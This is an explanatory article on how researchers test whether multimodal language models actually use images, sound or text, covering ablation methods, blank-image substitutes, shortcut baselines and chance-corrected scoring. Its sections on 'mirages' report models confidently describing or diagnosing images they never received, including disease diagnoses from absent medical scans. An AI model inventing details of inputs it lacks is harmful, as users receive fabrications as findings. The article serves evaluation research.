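# Do multimodal language models combine their inputs or rely on one? How ablation tests tell

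## What it means for a model to reason across text, images and sound

A multimodal language model is a large language model that accepts images, sound or video along with text. Researchers call each kind of input a modality. Developers usually judge these models by the share of test questions they answer correctly, but that share doesn't show which inputs the model used. Given a photograph and the question "What is the man holding?", a model may write "a phone" because it used the photograph or because the question alone made that a good guess. To find out, researchers remove or blank one input, keep the rest fixed and see how the answers change. This procedure, called modality ablation, matters most for tasks like sarcasm detection, where the words alone can point to the wrong answer.

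### How pictures and sound reach the language model

*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the design that most multimodal models share. Developers start with a language model already trained on large amounts of text and an encoder, a neural network that turns an image or a recording into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). A small connector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for tokens, its pieces of text. The picture, sound and words then form one sequence, and the language model's attention mechanism, which sets how much each position draws on the others, can combine them. Further training adapts the connector, and sometimes the whole model, to the new inputs.

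The parts differ greatly in size. In the model that *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026) describes, the language model has 8.19 billion of the 9.34 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or 88%. The image encoder has 0.42 billion and the audio encoder has 0.31 billion.

Some 2026 models have no separate encoders. Google's Gemma-4 12B applies one linear transformation to each 48-by-48-pixel square of an image and each 40-millisecond slice of sound, then passes the results straight to the language model. In principle, picture and text could mix from the first layer. Harwath and colleagues tested this by giving the model the same recordings with different texts and pictures. The representation of the sound hardly changed through the first 12 of the model's 48 layers. The researchers also ran text, image and sound through the early layers separately and merged them afterwards. On questions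 written to need both picture and sound, accuracy matched that of joint processing. The early layers had therefore become something like encoders, so the outline above roughly holds for these models too.

### Why the words may count for more

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder?*, suspect that text has an advantage over the other inputs because the language model has learned from text, text carries most of the training signal in the sentiment datasets they study, and images and sound reach the model only as converted features. *Words or Vision* (2025) found that ten vision-language models tended to follow the text when text and image disagreed. It offers a related explanation, that training data contain too much pure text relative to multimodal material.

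*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, a 2026 study from Meta and Oxford, tested how the order of training affects a model. Every model trained on one trillion tokens in total, but the text-only phase before images were introduced ranged from none to 800 billion tokens. The longer the text-only phase, the worse the model did on most visual tests. In a second set of runs, every model received the same amount of mixed training after its text-only phase, and those with a long text-only phase directed less attention to the image, which the paper calls "vision laziness". Some newer models, including Gemini, train on text and images together from the start, so this handicap may not affect all models equally.

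The number of tokens may also matter. An image or a video usually becomes far more tokens than the question beside it, and many of those tokens carry overlapping information. In *When Language Overrules*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) divided the average attention that a text token receives by the average for a non-text token. For an audio model on emotional speech, the ratio in the last layers was 1.16. When they repeated the sound tokens ten times, which added no information, it rose to 8.70. A model for graph data, whose tokens are few and dense, started at 0.20, meaning that a text token received less attention on average than a graph token.

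But attention is a poor guide to which inputs a model relies on, as Wu and colleagues themselves warn. They sorted one image model's test items by how strongly its attention was weighted towards the text. Removing the image cut accuracy from 30% to 10% in the fifth of items weighted most towards text, but raised it from 15% to 20% in the fifth weighted least towards text. The attention figures would have suggested the opposite pattern, which is a good reason to measure reliance by changing the inputs and scoring the answers.

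### Shortcuts, baselines and the lesson of visual question answering

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in a dataset without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. If most sarcastic captions in a collection end in a hashtag and few sincere ones do, the hashtag is a shortcut. A baseline is a deliberately simple or restricted method whose score serves as a point of comparison. In one set of video clips from Wang and colleagues, a rule that always answers "negative" is right 61.9% of the time, so a score of 62% is not evidence that a model trained on the same sources does more than guess the most common answer. A single-modality baseline is a model that only ever receives one kind of input.

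Both ideas have a history in visual question answering, where models answer free-form questions about pictures. *VQA* (2015), which introduced a widely used dataset, reported that simple baselines did surprisingly well, such as always answering "yes" or giving the most common answer for each type of question. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was correct for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", always answering "yes" was right 87% of the time, because people had written the questions while viewing the picture and seldom asked about things that were absent. *Yin and Yang* (2015) countered such guessing by having workers edit clip-art scenes until the answer to a yes-or-no question flipped. For photographs, Goyal and colleagues showed workers 24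 similar images and had them pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A question-only model trained on the old data scored 48.21% on the old test questions and 41.40% on the rebalanced ones, while the best model that also saw the image fell from 60.36% to 54.22%. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, describe the further repairs that followed as a cat-and-mouse game. They tested three open models on 23 benchmarks and found that only four depended solely on combining the image with the question. Several benchmarks built to defeat text-only guessing had become answerable from the image without the question. Current models still have the old problem. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) traces errors to the wording of questions, and Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that frontier models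 kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the image.

### Sufficiency, dependence and combination

Results like these invite the conclusion that a model "ignores the image", which runs together three different claims.

Sufficiency is a property of the data. A caption is sufficient if someone who had only the caption could work out the answer. Researchers test this with a single-modality baseline, in which they train or prompt a model on captions alone and score it. A high score on items the model hasn't seen before shows that captions are sufficient for that dataset. A low score is weaker evidence that they are insufficient, since a better caption-only model might have found a cue that this one missed.

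A model depends on an input if changing that input would change its answer, and ablation tests this. A model may depend on a picture even when the text of the question is almost sufficient. "What colour is the banana?" nearly always has the answer "yellow", but a model may still use the picture and answer "green" for an unripe one. Dependence also doesn't show how the model acquired its skill. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on geometry questions with a gray canvas in place of every diagram. It still improved about half as much as a model trained with the real diagrams, but the improvement appeared only when it was given real diagrams at test time.

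Combination is the most demanding claim. It requires a cross-modal interaction: information about the answer that exists only in the two inputs together. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, make this precise by contrasting interactive models with additive ones. An additive model computes

$$f(t,v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v),$$

where $t$ is the text and $v$ the image. The text contributes a fixed number of points whatever the image, and the image does likewise. Such a model depends on both inputs, so removing either one can hurt it, and it can outscore both single-modality baselines. It still never reads one input in the light of the other. Testing for combination therefore takes either items in which the same caption demands different answers beside different pictures, or a calculation that strips the interactions out of a model's scores and checks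 what accuracy is left.

### Four captioned pictures

A toy dataset shows the difference. It pairs each of two captions with each of two pictures, and a pair counts as sarcastic when the caption and picture disagree.

| | Sunny picture | Stormy picture |
|---|---|---|
| "Lovely weather" | sincere | sarcastic |
| "Awful weather" | sarcastic | sincere |

Suppose a test pairs each of two captions with each of two pictures, and an item is sarcastic if its caption and picture disagree. A model that receives only the caption must give the same answer for both pictures paired with it, so it gets one of them wrong and scores 50% across the four items. A model that receives only the picture also scores 50%. A model that receives both can get all four right by checking whether they disagree.

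An additive model cannot reach 100%. If a positive total means "sarcastic", the two sincere items require lovely + sunny and awful + stormy both to be negative, so the four numbers must sum to less than zero. But the two sarcastic items require lovely + stormy and awful + sunny both to be positive, so the same sum must be greater than zero. The model can still get three of the four items right. With lovely at −1, awful at +1, sunny at 0 and stormy at +2, it misclassifies only the stormy picture with "Awful weather". This model scores 75%, well above the 50% of either baseline, and loses accuracy if either input is removed. It would pass most casual checks for multimodal reasoning even though its inputs do not interact.

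Hessel and Lee ran a larger version of this puzzle. They used two random 100-dimensional vectors in place of text and image, and the label depended on whether their dot product was positive. A linear model, which is additive, got 52.8% right, close to guessing, and a neural network got 99.0%. The four-item pattern is called "exclusive or" in logic. By the measures in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), each input alone carries zero bits of information about the answer, and the two together carry one bit, enough to settle a yes-or-no question.

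### Why sarcasm, and why real sarcasm is messier

Sarcasm resembles the weather puzzle because the intended meaning differs from the literal one, and the clue may be in a picture, a face or a tone of voice. A model's errors on sarcasm can also show which input it followed. In one clip from Wang and colleagues, a speaker says sarcastically that "there's no place I would rather be than here". A vision-language model judged the sentiment correctly from the muted video, but when it also received the transcript, it followed the literal meaning of the words and got the sentiment wrong.

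In real examples, a clash between caption and picture is not enough to make the caption sarcastic, since a caption taken from an unrelated photograph also clashes. *PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026) tests this distinction with sarcastic, literal and merely mismatched captions for the same images. Two human annotators gave the intended answer on 85.8% of the items they judged, so some of the intended answers are open to dispute. A classifier that received only the captions scored 99.6%, so a model can also do well on the test without using the picture. The sarcastic captions came from an existing dataset and a language model wrote the literal ones, so the texts differed in more than their relation to the picture.

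People also disagree about which inputs convey sarcasm. On MUStARD, a collection of sarcastic and sincere video clips, Liang and colleagues estimated that the combination of inputs carried 0.30 bits about the label, compared with 0.01 bits in either input alone. But when they asked annotators how much the words alone revealed the sarcasm, agreement was −0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. At least some readers can recognise many sarcastic sentences from the text alone, so a text-only model can legitimately classify those items correctly.

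### False positives, F1 and AUROC

Accuracy alone can make a sarcasm detector look better than it is, because sincere remarks usually outnumber sarcastic ones. Suppose 20 of 100 remarks are sarcastic, and a model flags 25 as sarcastic, 15 of them correctly. The other ten are false positives, sincere remarks that the model calls sarcastic. The model's accuracy is 85%, but a model that never flags anything would score 80%.

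F1 ignores the easy sincere cases. It combines precision, the share of flagged items that are right (15 of 25, or 60%), with recall, the share of sarcastic items that the model flags (15 of 20, or 75%):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 60 \times 75}{60 + 75} \approx 66.7.$$

The model that never flags anything gets an F1 of 0.

AUROC applies when a model gives each item a graded score instead of a yes or no. It is the chance that a randomly chosen sarcastic item scores higher than a randomly chosen sincere one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose two sarcastic remarks score 0.9 and 0.4, and two sincere ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The sarcastic remark scores higher in three of the four sarcastic-sincere pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

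Because AUROC measures only the ranking, it can be high even when the answers are bad. If the sarcastic remarks score 0.4 and 0.3, the sincere ones score 0.2 and 0.1, and the model labels a remark sarcastic only above 0.5, the ranking is perfect but the model misses every sarcastic remark. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models Mukhametsharip and colleagues tested, came close to this. Its AUROC was 90.0%, but it answered "no" to most of the sarcastic captions, and it got both the sarcastic and the mismatched caption right for only 13.4% of the images.

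## How to remove an input, and what to tell the model about it

In a modality ablation, any difference between the two runs other than the removed input can also change the scores, so most of the work is keeping everything else the same.

### The procedure

1. Fix the items, the prompt, the model version, its settings and the scoring rule.
2. Run every item with all its inputs.
3. Change one input and run the same items again.
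4. Score both runs by the same rule, counting refusals and answers in the wrong format separately.

Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) closely followed the first three steps in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, using PoVisLE, a set of 2,366 questions about pictures of Polish life, history and language. They removed the image, left the prompt unchanged and applied the same scoring rules. GPT-5.4's score fell from 65.9% to 27.9%, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 65.6% to 17.9%.

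Settings and prompts can easily end up differing between runs with and without an input. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort with images but at medium effort without them, because high effort sometimes caused endless loops in the runs without images. They found no significant difference between the two effort levels on the datasets they checked, so the mismatch probably did little harm.

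Changing the prompt when removing an input makes a fall in score harder to interpret. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 522 questions about images and video clips that people answer easily, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and clips and 6.6% without them. The paper describes the prompt as unchanged, but the system prompt it lists for the run without images and clips tells the model not to guess when it lacks information. A model that obeyed perfectly would score close to zero even on two-choice questions, where guessing would get half right. Some of the 47-point fall may therefore come from the instruction.

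In the same experiment, Guo and colleagues ran each question three times. Without the images and clips, the model got 67 questions right at least once but only four right every time. With a single run, most of the questions that seemed answerable without the image would have been ones the model guessed correctly by luck.

### What to put in place of the image

Researchers can take a picture away in several ways, and each leaves something in or adds something new.

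| Change | What the model still receives | What the change can add |
|---|---|---|
| No image | The text, including any mention of an image | Refusals and answers in the wrong format |
| Grey or black canvas | The text and a picture of the usual size | A strange picture, which may trigger a default answer |
| Random noise | The text and a picture of the usual size | A texture that the model may try to interpret |
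| Another item's image | The text and an ordinary picture | Evidence for a wrong answer or, by accident, the right one |
| Caption | The text and whatever the caption mentions | The caption writer's choices and mistakes |
| Image without the question | The picture and any answer options | Uncertainty about what the task is |

Leaving the image out can produce badly misleading numbers, even though it looks like the cleanest choice. *Beyond Correct Answers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 48 pairs of photographs. Each pair came with one statement that one object was to the left of another, which was true of one photograph and false of the other. As in the weather puzzle, a model that is given only the text scores 50% if it always gives the same answer to the same statement.

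GPT-4o scored 65.6% with the real photographs and 50% with a grey canvas, a drop of 15.6 points. With no image, it scored 0% because none of its answers took the required form of "A" or "B". The no-image test alone would therefore make GPT-4o seem about four times as dependent on the photographs as the grey-canvas test does. Four other models, including GPT-4.1-mini, scored 50% on both tests.

Llama-3.2-11B-Vision scored 24.2% with the real photographs, 35.4% with no image and 45.1% with a grey canvas. It scored lowest with the photographs because more of its answers were in the wrong format, 55% compared with 29% with no image and 10% with the canvas. Among the answers in the right format, 53.8% were correct with the photographs and 50% without them, so the photographs helped slightly at most.

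Ye and colleagues, who trained a geometry model on grey canvases, also tested models on them. The models gave the same default answer every time, and since it wasn't among the possible answers, they scored 0 out of 200 in nearly every test. They refused only when the image was missing. Researchers therefore have to read the answers to tell whether a blind score of zero means that the model refused, used the wrong format or fell back on a useless default.

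A researcher can avoid strange inputs by shuffling the images across a test, so that every image still appears but is paired with a different question. However, the new image also has content. If the question is whether the heart looks enlarged, the model may answer correctly for another patient's X-ray and be marked wrong. This can push the score below what the model gets with a blank image. Shuffling therefore tests whether the model's answers follow the particular image it receives, while a blank image shows how it answers without visual evidence.

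Replacing an image or video with a caption tests whether a description in words would have been enough. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SAW-BENCH* with videos that people recorded on smart glasses while walking around. The questions are about the wearer's position, movement and surroundings. GPT-5.2 scored 31.3% with the question alone, 31.3% with a general caption it wrote itself, and 41.0% with the video. Random guessing would give 27.5%. The caption didn't change the overall score, but it raised the score on questions about the shape of the wearer's route from 36.6% to 41.6% and lowered it on questions about changes in the scene from 38.0% to 32.0%.

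A different caption might still contain the answer, because a single general caption leaves out most of what a specific question might ask about.

### Removing the question instead

Researchers usually remove the image, but they can remove the question just as easily. Kołos and colleagues did this, keeping the image and, for multiple-choice items, the answer options.

For these items, they rotated the options and counted each one as correct only if the model chose the right option in every order. A model that guesses at random among four options passes with probability $(1/4)^4$, or about 0.4%, so lucky guesses barely affect the score.

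The best model, Qwen3.5-397B with its reasoning mode on, scored 65.9% on the complete multiple-choice items. It scored 29.1% without the image, but still scored 56.0% without the question. Across the six set-ups tested, removing the question lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 5 to 17 points. Accuracy fell to about chance on yes-or-no items and to 0% on open-ended ones, as expected when the model doesn't know the question.

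The likely explanation is that often only one option fits the picture. If a photograph shows a plate of dumplings and only one option names a kind of dumpling, a model can choose it without the question. While building the test, Kołos and colleagues tried to prevent this by revising items that models often solved from the picture and options alone, but much of the problem remained. The no-image run shows that the models needed the picture, but it wouldn't have revealed that on many of these items they didn't need to combine it with the question.

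A gap between two models' no-image scores may also reflect how they guess more than how much they use pictures. On multiple-choice items, Claude Sonnet 5 fell to 4.4% without the image and GPT-5.4 to 24.0%, although their scores with the image were close. Claude may have declined to answer, or guessed differently each time the options moved, which sharply lowers a score under this scoring rule. On yes-or-no items it scored 48.3% without the image, which suggests it rarely refused there.

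### Blank images may be unfamiliar

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that ordinary training does not specify what a model should do when the picture is missing or unrelated to the question. Training rewards the model for predicting the right answer to a question about a matching picture. If training never includes blank or mismatched pictures, it cannot correct how the model responds to them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers about the picture that would most likely have come with the question. It is hard to check whether commercial training data include blank or mismatched pictures, because developers rarely publish the data.

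Their experiments show that the choice of replacement matters a great deal. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same questions with three kinds of replacement image. The model answered as though the image supported the question for 73.9% of black images, 37.5% of wrong images from the same field and 23.7% of images from a different field. An experimenter who tested only black images would judge this model much more harshly than one who tested only images from a different field.

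They then retrained the model in several ways. Training only on questions with their proper images raised the rate over all three wrong inputs from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding black images, with a refusal as the correct response, reduced the rate on black images to zero, but the rate on both kinds of wrong image was still 91.6%, because the model had learned to refuse black images but not to check whether an image matched the question.

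A grey canvas might reduce a model's score because the model needed the picture, or because the canvas is an unusual input and the model responds to it strangely. This is a fairly strong reason not to rely on a single replacement. If a grey canvas and a shuffled image lead to the same conclusion, the second explanation becomes much less likely.

### Do models point out that an image is missing?

Asadi and colleagues tested whether models point out that an image is missing, as a person usually would. Their test set, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, licence plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. Each question, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", refers to a picture, but the message contains only text. When a question could be mistaken for a general knowledge question, such as one about the phase of the moon,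 the researchers added an instruction to answer from the image.

They call it a "mirage" when a model describes visual features of an image it never received, without expressing doubt. To count mirages, they had GPT-5 check whether each response mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither. This rule is somewhat broader than the definition, since it also counts bare answers such as "Spanish" that describe nothing.

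The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and on average they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. The details were often very precise. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a missing image of a crowd. When asked to name the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Ordinary evaluation prompts made this worse. With an added instruction to "base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time. Stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rates. Both additions imply that a picture exists. Prompts like these are common in testing, so a blind run with an unchanged prompt often contains a false statement about the input.

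Gemini 3 Pro often diagnosed disease from medical images it had not been given. Asadi and colleagues asked it to describe and diagnose a skin photograph, heart tracing, brain scan, chest X-ray or tissue slide, 200 times each, with a prompt worded as if the image were attached. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common individual results, but the diseases together outnumbered them. Melanoma, carcinoma and a severe type of heart attack came up often.

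Part of this may be a sensible guess about the missing picture, since people who ask for a diagnosis usually have a reason to worry, and medical images tend to enter datasets because they show something abnormal. The result is just as dangerous when an upload fails, because the user receives the guess as a finding.

### Newer models and the problem of counting

Later studies find similar behaviour in newer models, though the rates depend heavily on how they are counted. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with proper images, black images and two kinds of unrelated image. It reports mirages as a share of all items, including the quarter that had the proper image, so the highest possible rate is 75%. Dividing the reported rates by 0.75 gives the share of black or unrelated images on which a model answered without expressing uncertainty, which was 76%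 for Claude Opus 4.8, 92% for Kimi K3 and 97% for GPT-5.4.

Miah and colleagues then asked each model to classify the picture as related, unrelated or blank, as well as answer the question. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly accepted 15% of the unsuitable pictures, Kimi K3 16% and GPT-5.4 24%. These models could usually identify an unsuitable picture when asked, so their failure to mention the mismatch under the ordinary prompt wasn't mainly due to an inability to detect it. Many weaker models improved much less with this prompt, and BLIP2, an older open model, accepted every unsuitable picture. The comparison between the prompts is imperfect because another model judged the free answers for uncertainty, while the classification test used each model's own label.

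The choice of judge can change the result a lot. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures from Miah and colleagues imply a rate of 98% on unsuitable inputs, while Ahmed and colleagues found 45% on a similar set. The two studies used different prompts and items, but their judges also applied different rules. Miah and colleagues' judge looked only for uncertainty in the response. Ahmed and colleagues' judge also received a description of the picture the model had seen, and it didn't count a response that correctly described an unrelated picture.

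Ahmed and colleagues compared both types of judge with human labels on 420 responses, some from retrained models. People agreed with about 60% of the mirages the better-informed judge flagged and 48% of those the text-only judge flagged, so both judges overcount mirages. Phantom-0 is less prone to this error because there is no unrelated picture for a model to describe correctly. *Mirage Probes* (2026) instead labels mirages by comparing a model's responses with and without the image.

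The blind run of GPT-6 Astra suggests that a stronger model still invents visual details, even when told not to guess. One question asked what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and what visible evidence supported this. Without the picture, the model answered that it was a flash flood or mudflow and cited torn banks, uprooted trees and broken logs, and its answer passed. Guo and colleagues give only examples of such inventions, so their result can't be compared with the other mirage rates.

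### Two ways to ask without the image

A researcher who leaves out the image has to decide whether to tell the model. Asadi and colleagues compared the two options on GPT-5.1. Their as-if prompt asked the question as though the image were there. Their guess prompt kept the same text but added that the image was missing and told the model to give its best guess and write down its reason.

They used three multiple-choice tests: MicroVQA, with 1,042 questions about microscope images; MedXpertQA-MM, with 2,000 medical questions; and MMMU-Pro, with 1,730 questions from 30 academic subjects. Accuracy was lower with the guess prompt on all three. On MMMU-Pro, the as-if prompt did better in 23 subjects, the guess prompt did better in five, and two were tied. If both prompts were equally good and the subjects were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in 1,100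 tries. So the difference is probably real, at least for this model and this wording.

Asadi and colleagues take this result as a sign that the model operates in two modes. They suggest that it reasons cautiously from the text when told to guess, but constructs an imaginary picture when asked as if the image were there, which leads it to use hidden patterns in the test that it otherwise doesn't use. They acknowledge that this is an inference, since they didn't examine the model's internal workings.

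The scores can't carry that much weight, because several duller explanations would produce the same drop:

- **Refusals.** The paper gives no count of refusals under the guess prompt. They ought to be rare, since the prompt asks outright for a guess and the rest of the text demands exactly one option. But GPT-4o's 0% in the test by Ma and colleagues also came under a prompt that demanded "A" or "B".
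- **Less reasoning.** A model that knows it is guessing may settle for a plausible option sooner. GPT-6 Astra spent an average of 1,046 tokens on reasoning in its blind run and 2,896 with the images and clips. That was a different model on different questions, but the same thing could have happened here.
- **The request for a reason.** Only the guess prompt asked for one, so the two prompts differ in more than the admission that the image is missing.
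- **Sensitivity to wording.** Asadi and colleagues themselves found that naming the test in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. If one sentence can raise a blind score without any change in what the model believes about the image, another sentence can presumably lower it.

A better experiment would use three blind prompts: the ordinary one, the same prompt with a request for a reason, and a third that adds a statement that the image is missing. The researcher would record refusals and the length of the reasoning, and compare accuracy on questions that the model answered under all three. If accuracy dropped only when the model was told the image was missing, and refusals or shorter reasoning didn't explain the drop, that would be much better evidence for two modes. The researcher could also tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to imagine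 one. If that restored accuracy, the model would be capable of the same reasoning either way and would be following instructions.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the two-prompt comparison on newer models. Test developers often use a guess prompt to find questions that don't need the image. If models do worse under that prompt, whatever the reason, the developers will miss some of these questions. The as-if prompt is the cleaner ablation because the text stays the same, and the guess prompt is useful as a second run.

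### What a report of an ablation must state

- The exact model version and its settings in each run, including reasoning effort.
- The full prompt in each run, including any sentence that implies an image exists or admits that it is missing.
- What replaced the input and, for a swapped image, how the researchers chose it.
- The number of items and the number of attempts at each.
- The scoring rule and, if a model did the judging, how well it agreed with people.
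- The number of refusals and wrong-format answers in each run.
- The score with all inputs, the score with one removed, and the score that guessing would give.

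## How to score a test with an input removed

Running a test with and without the image gives two scores, the sighted accuracy and the blind accuracy. The answer format gives a third, the accuracy of pure guessing. Researchers combine these numbers in different ways, and whether a model seems to rely on the image can depend on the method they choose.

### Three measures

Subtracting blind accuracy from sighted accuracy gives the number of points the image adds. Asadi and colleagues instead divide blind accuracy by sighted accuracy and call the result the mirage score. A mirage score of 80% means the model kept four fifths of its accuracy without the image. The mirage score is easy to confuse with the mirage rate, which is how often a model describes an image it was not given.

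Random guessing raises the mirage score. Suppose a model scores 80% with images, but without them gets nothing from the text and guesses at random. On yes-or-no questions it still gets 50% right, for a mirage score of 62.5%. On questions with ten options it gets 10% right, for a mirage score of 12.5%.

Ye and colleagues remove this effect by subtracting the guessing score from both accuracies:

$$\text{chance-corrected retention} = \frac{\text{blind} - \text{chance}}{\text{sighted} - \text{chance}}$$

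Chance is $1/k$ for a question with $k$ options and zero for a question that models answer in their own words, averaged over all the questions. A result of 0 means the blind model did no better than guessing, and 1 means the image added nothing.

The formula follows from a simple picture of how a model takes a test. Say it knows the answers to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

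$$a = K + (1-K)c, \quad\text{so}\quad K = \frac{a-c}{1-c},$$

where $c$ is chance. Dividing the blind $K$ by the sighted $K$ cancels the $1-c$ and leaves the formula above. Real models are messier, because they can have partial knowledge. A model that can rule out two of four options on every question scores 50%, and the formula treats it as knowing a third of the answers.

Ye and colleagues applied both ratios to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. These are four of their multiple-choice results, with the difference added:

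| Test | Guessing | Blind | Sighted | Difference | Mirage score | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK (visual perception) | 37.7% | 40.9% | 49.3% | 8.4 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse (maths with diagrams) | 26.0% | 39.4% | 46.5% | 7.1 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMVP (two-choice questions) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 66.0% | 16.0 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| MMStar (general questions) | 26.9% | 26.1% | 55.4% | 29.3 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

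BLINK and MathVerse get similar results on both the mirage score and the difference. But BLINK questions have fewer options on average, so guessing alone gets 37.7%. Without images, the model scored only 3 points above guessing on BLINK and 13 points above it on MathVerse, probably because the text of a maths problem often repeats what the diagram shows. On MMVP, the model kept three quarters of its accuracy without the images, but that was no better than guessing between two options.

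### Where the correction goes wrong

Subtracting chance makes the scores smaller and therefore noisier. For BLINK, the 95% interval is 0.78 to 0.88 for the mirage score and 0.09 to 0.45 for the corrected score. MMVP has only 300 questions, and the interval for its corrected score is −0.42 to 0.34.

The corrected ratio is useless if the model barely beats guessing even with images. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the open model InternVL3-9B scored 29.4% with images, where guessing would give 26.8%. Its retention was −2.4, with an interval from −18 to 6.5. Google's Gemma-3 scored 13.5% with images on the same questions, well below guessing, and Ye and colleagues rightly left its retention undefined.

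Retention also depends on what counts as chance. HallusionBench asks yes-or-no questions that models answer in their own words. Qwen's retention on it was 0.79 with chance set at zero and −0.26 with chance set at 50%. The second figure is more informative because the blind model scored 47.5%, about the same as random guessing. A negative result does not mean that the text misled the model, since refusals and answers in the wrong format also pull a score below chance.

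The plain difference avoids these problems, but it is a net figure. Adding an image can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so a difference of 28 points could be 35 points of gains and 7 of losses. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a test of everyday visual judgement by Guo and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra sometimes correctly said which side of a player a puck had passed on without seeing the scene. When it could see the scene, it was wrong all three times. Counting the answers that changed in each direction takes little extra work and shows how many became wrong when the image was added.

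### What four frontier models kept

In the best-known result of this kind, Asadi and colleagues ran four models from 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) with and without images or video, leaving the prompts unchanged. They used six tests: MMMU-Pro, MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM, VQA-RAD (430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images), and two video tests, Video-MME and Video-MMMU. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images or video. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across individual tests and tended to be higher on the medical ones.

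Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model on every test, accuracy without the images was larger than the gain from adding them. They conclude that the non-visual part of each score is larger than the visual part.

In other words, every mirage score was above 50%, which is a low bar when questions have few answer options. On a yes-or-no test like VQA-RAD, a model that guesses at random without the image will exceed that unless its sighted score is perfect. The comparison is more meaningful if it counts only the part of the blind score that is above chance.

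Asadi and colleagues published enough counts to do this for three of the tests, given the number of options per question. They describe their MMMU-Pro questions as having four options, so chance is 25%. *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses five options for questions with images, so chance is 20%. MicroVQA questions have up to five options, but *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) gives the random score as 22.0%, so some must have fewer.

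The following figures for GPT-5.1 are calculated from the published counts and scores. They do not appear in this form in any of the papers.

| | MMMU-Pro | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without images | 829 of 1,730 | 456 of 1,042 | 877 of 2,000 |
| Blind accuracy | 47.9% | 43.8% | 43.9% |
| Sighted accuracy | 76.0% | 61.5% | 65.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Blind gain over guessing | 22.9 points | 21.8 points | 23.9 points |
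| Image adds | 28.1 points | 17.7 points | 21.6 points |
| Mirage score | 63% | 71% | 67% |
| Chance-corrected retention | 45% | 55% | 52% |

On MMMU-Pro, the image adds more than the text does, which reverses the claim. On the other two tests the non-visual part is still larger, though on MedXpertQA-MM the gap is small enough to be sampling error. The MMMU-Pro result also depends on the number of answer options. With five options the two parts would be almost equal, and with more than five the original claim would hold.

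Overall, GPT-5.1 got about half of its above-guessing accuracy from the text alone. That is a lot for tests of visual understanding, especially since MMMU-Pro had already been filtered to remove questions that text-only models could answer.

An average can hide large differences between models. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's corrected retention was 57% on MMMU-Pro, 55% on MicroVQA and 64% on MedXpertQA-MM, while Gemini 3 Pro's was 35%, 22% and 31%. The newer model scored higher with images and lower without them on all three tests. It may have relied on the images more, or it may have answered fewer questions without them, although the prompts told it to pick exactly one option.

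Gemini 3 Pro's results also contradict the original claim, even without correcting for guessing. Without the images, it answered 335 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly (32.1%), and the images added 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without the images, and they added 39.9 points. The word "every" in the claim is therefore too strong, even though the counts come from a later experiment in the same paper and may belong to a different run from the one behind the claim.

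### A text-only model on a chest X-ray test

A blind run shows what a particular model can do without the image. Researchers train a single-modality baseline on text alone to find out how much of a test *any* model could answer that way. Asadi and colleagues did this for ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 four-option questions about chest X-rays.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot accept images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA's public training set, with the X-rays removed. The model was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions earlier. On test questions it had not trained on, it beat every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations comparable to the reference ones, describing features of X-rays it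 had never received, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that a model used the image.

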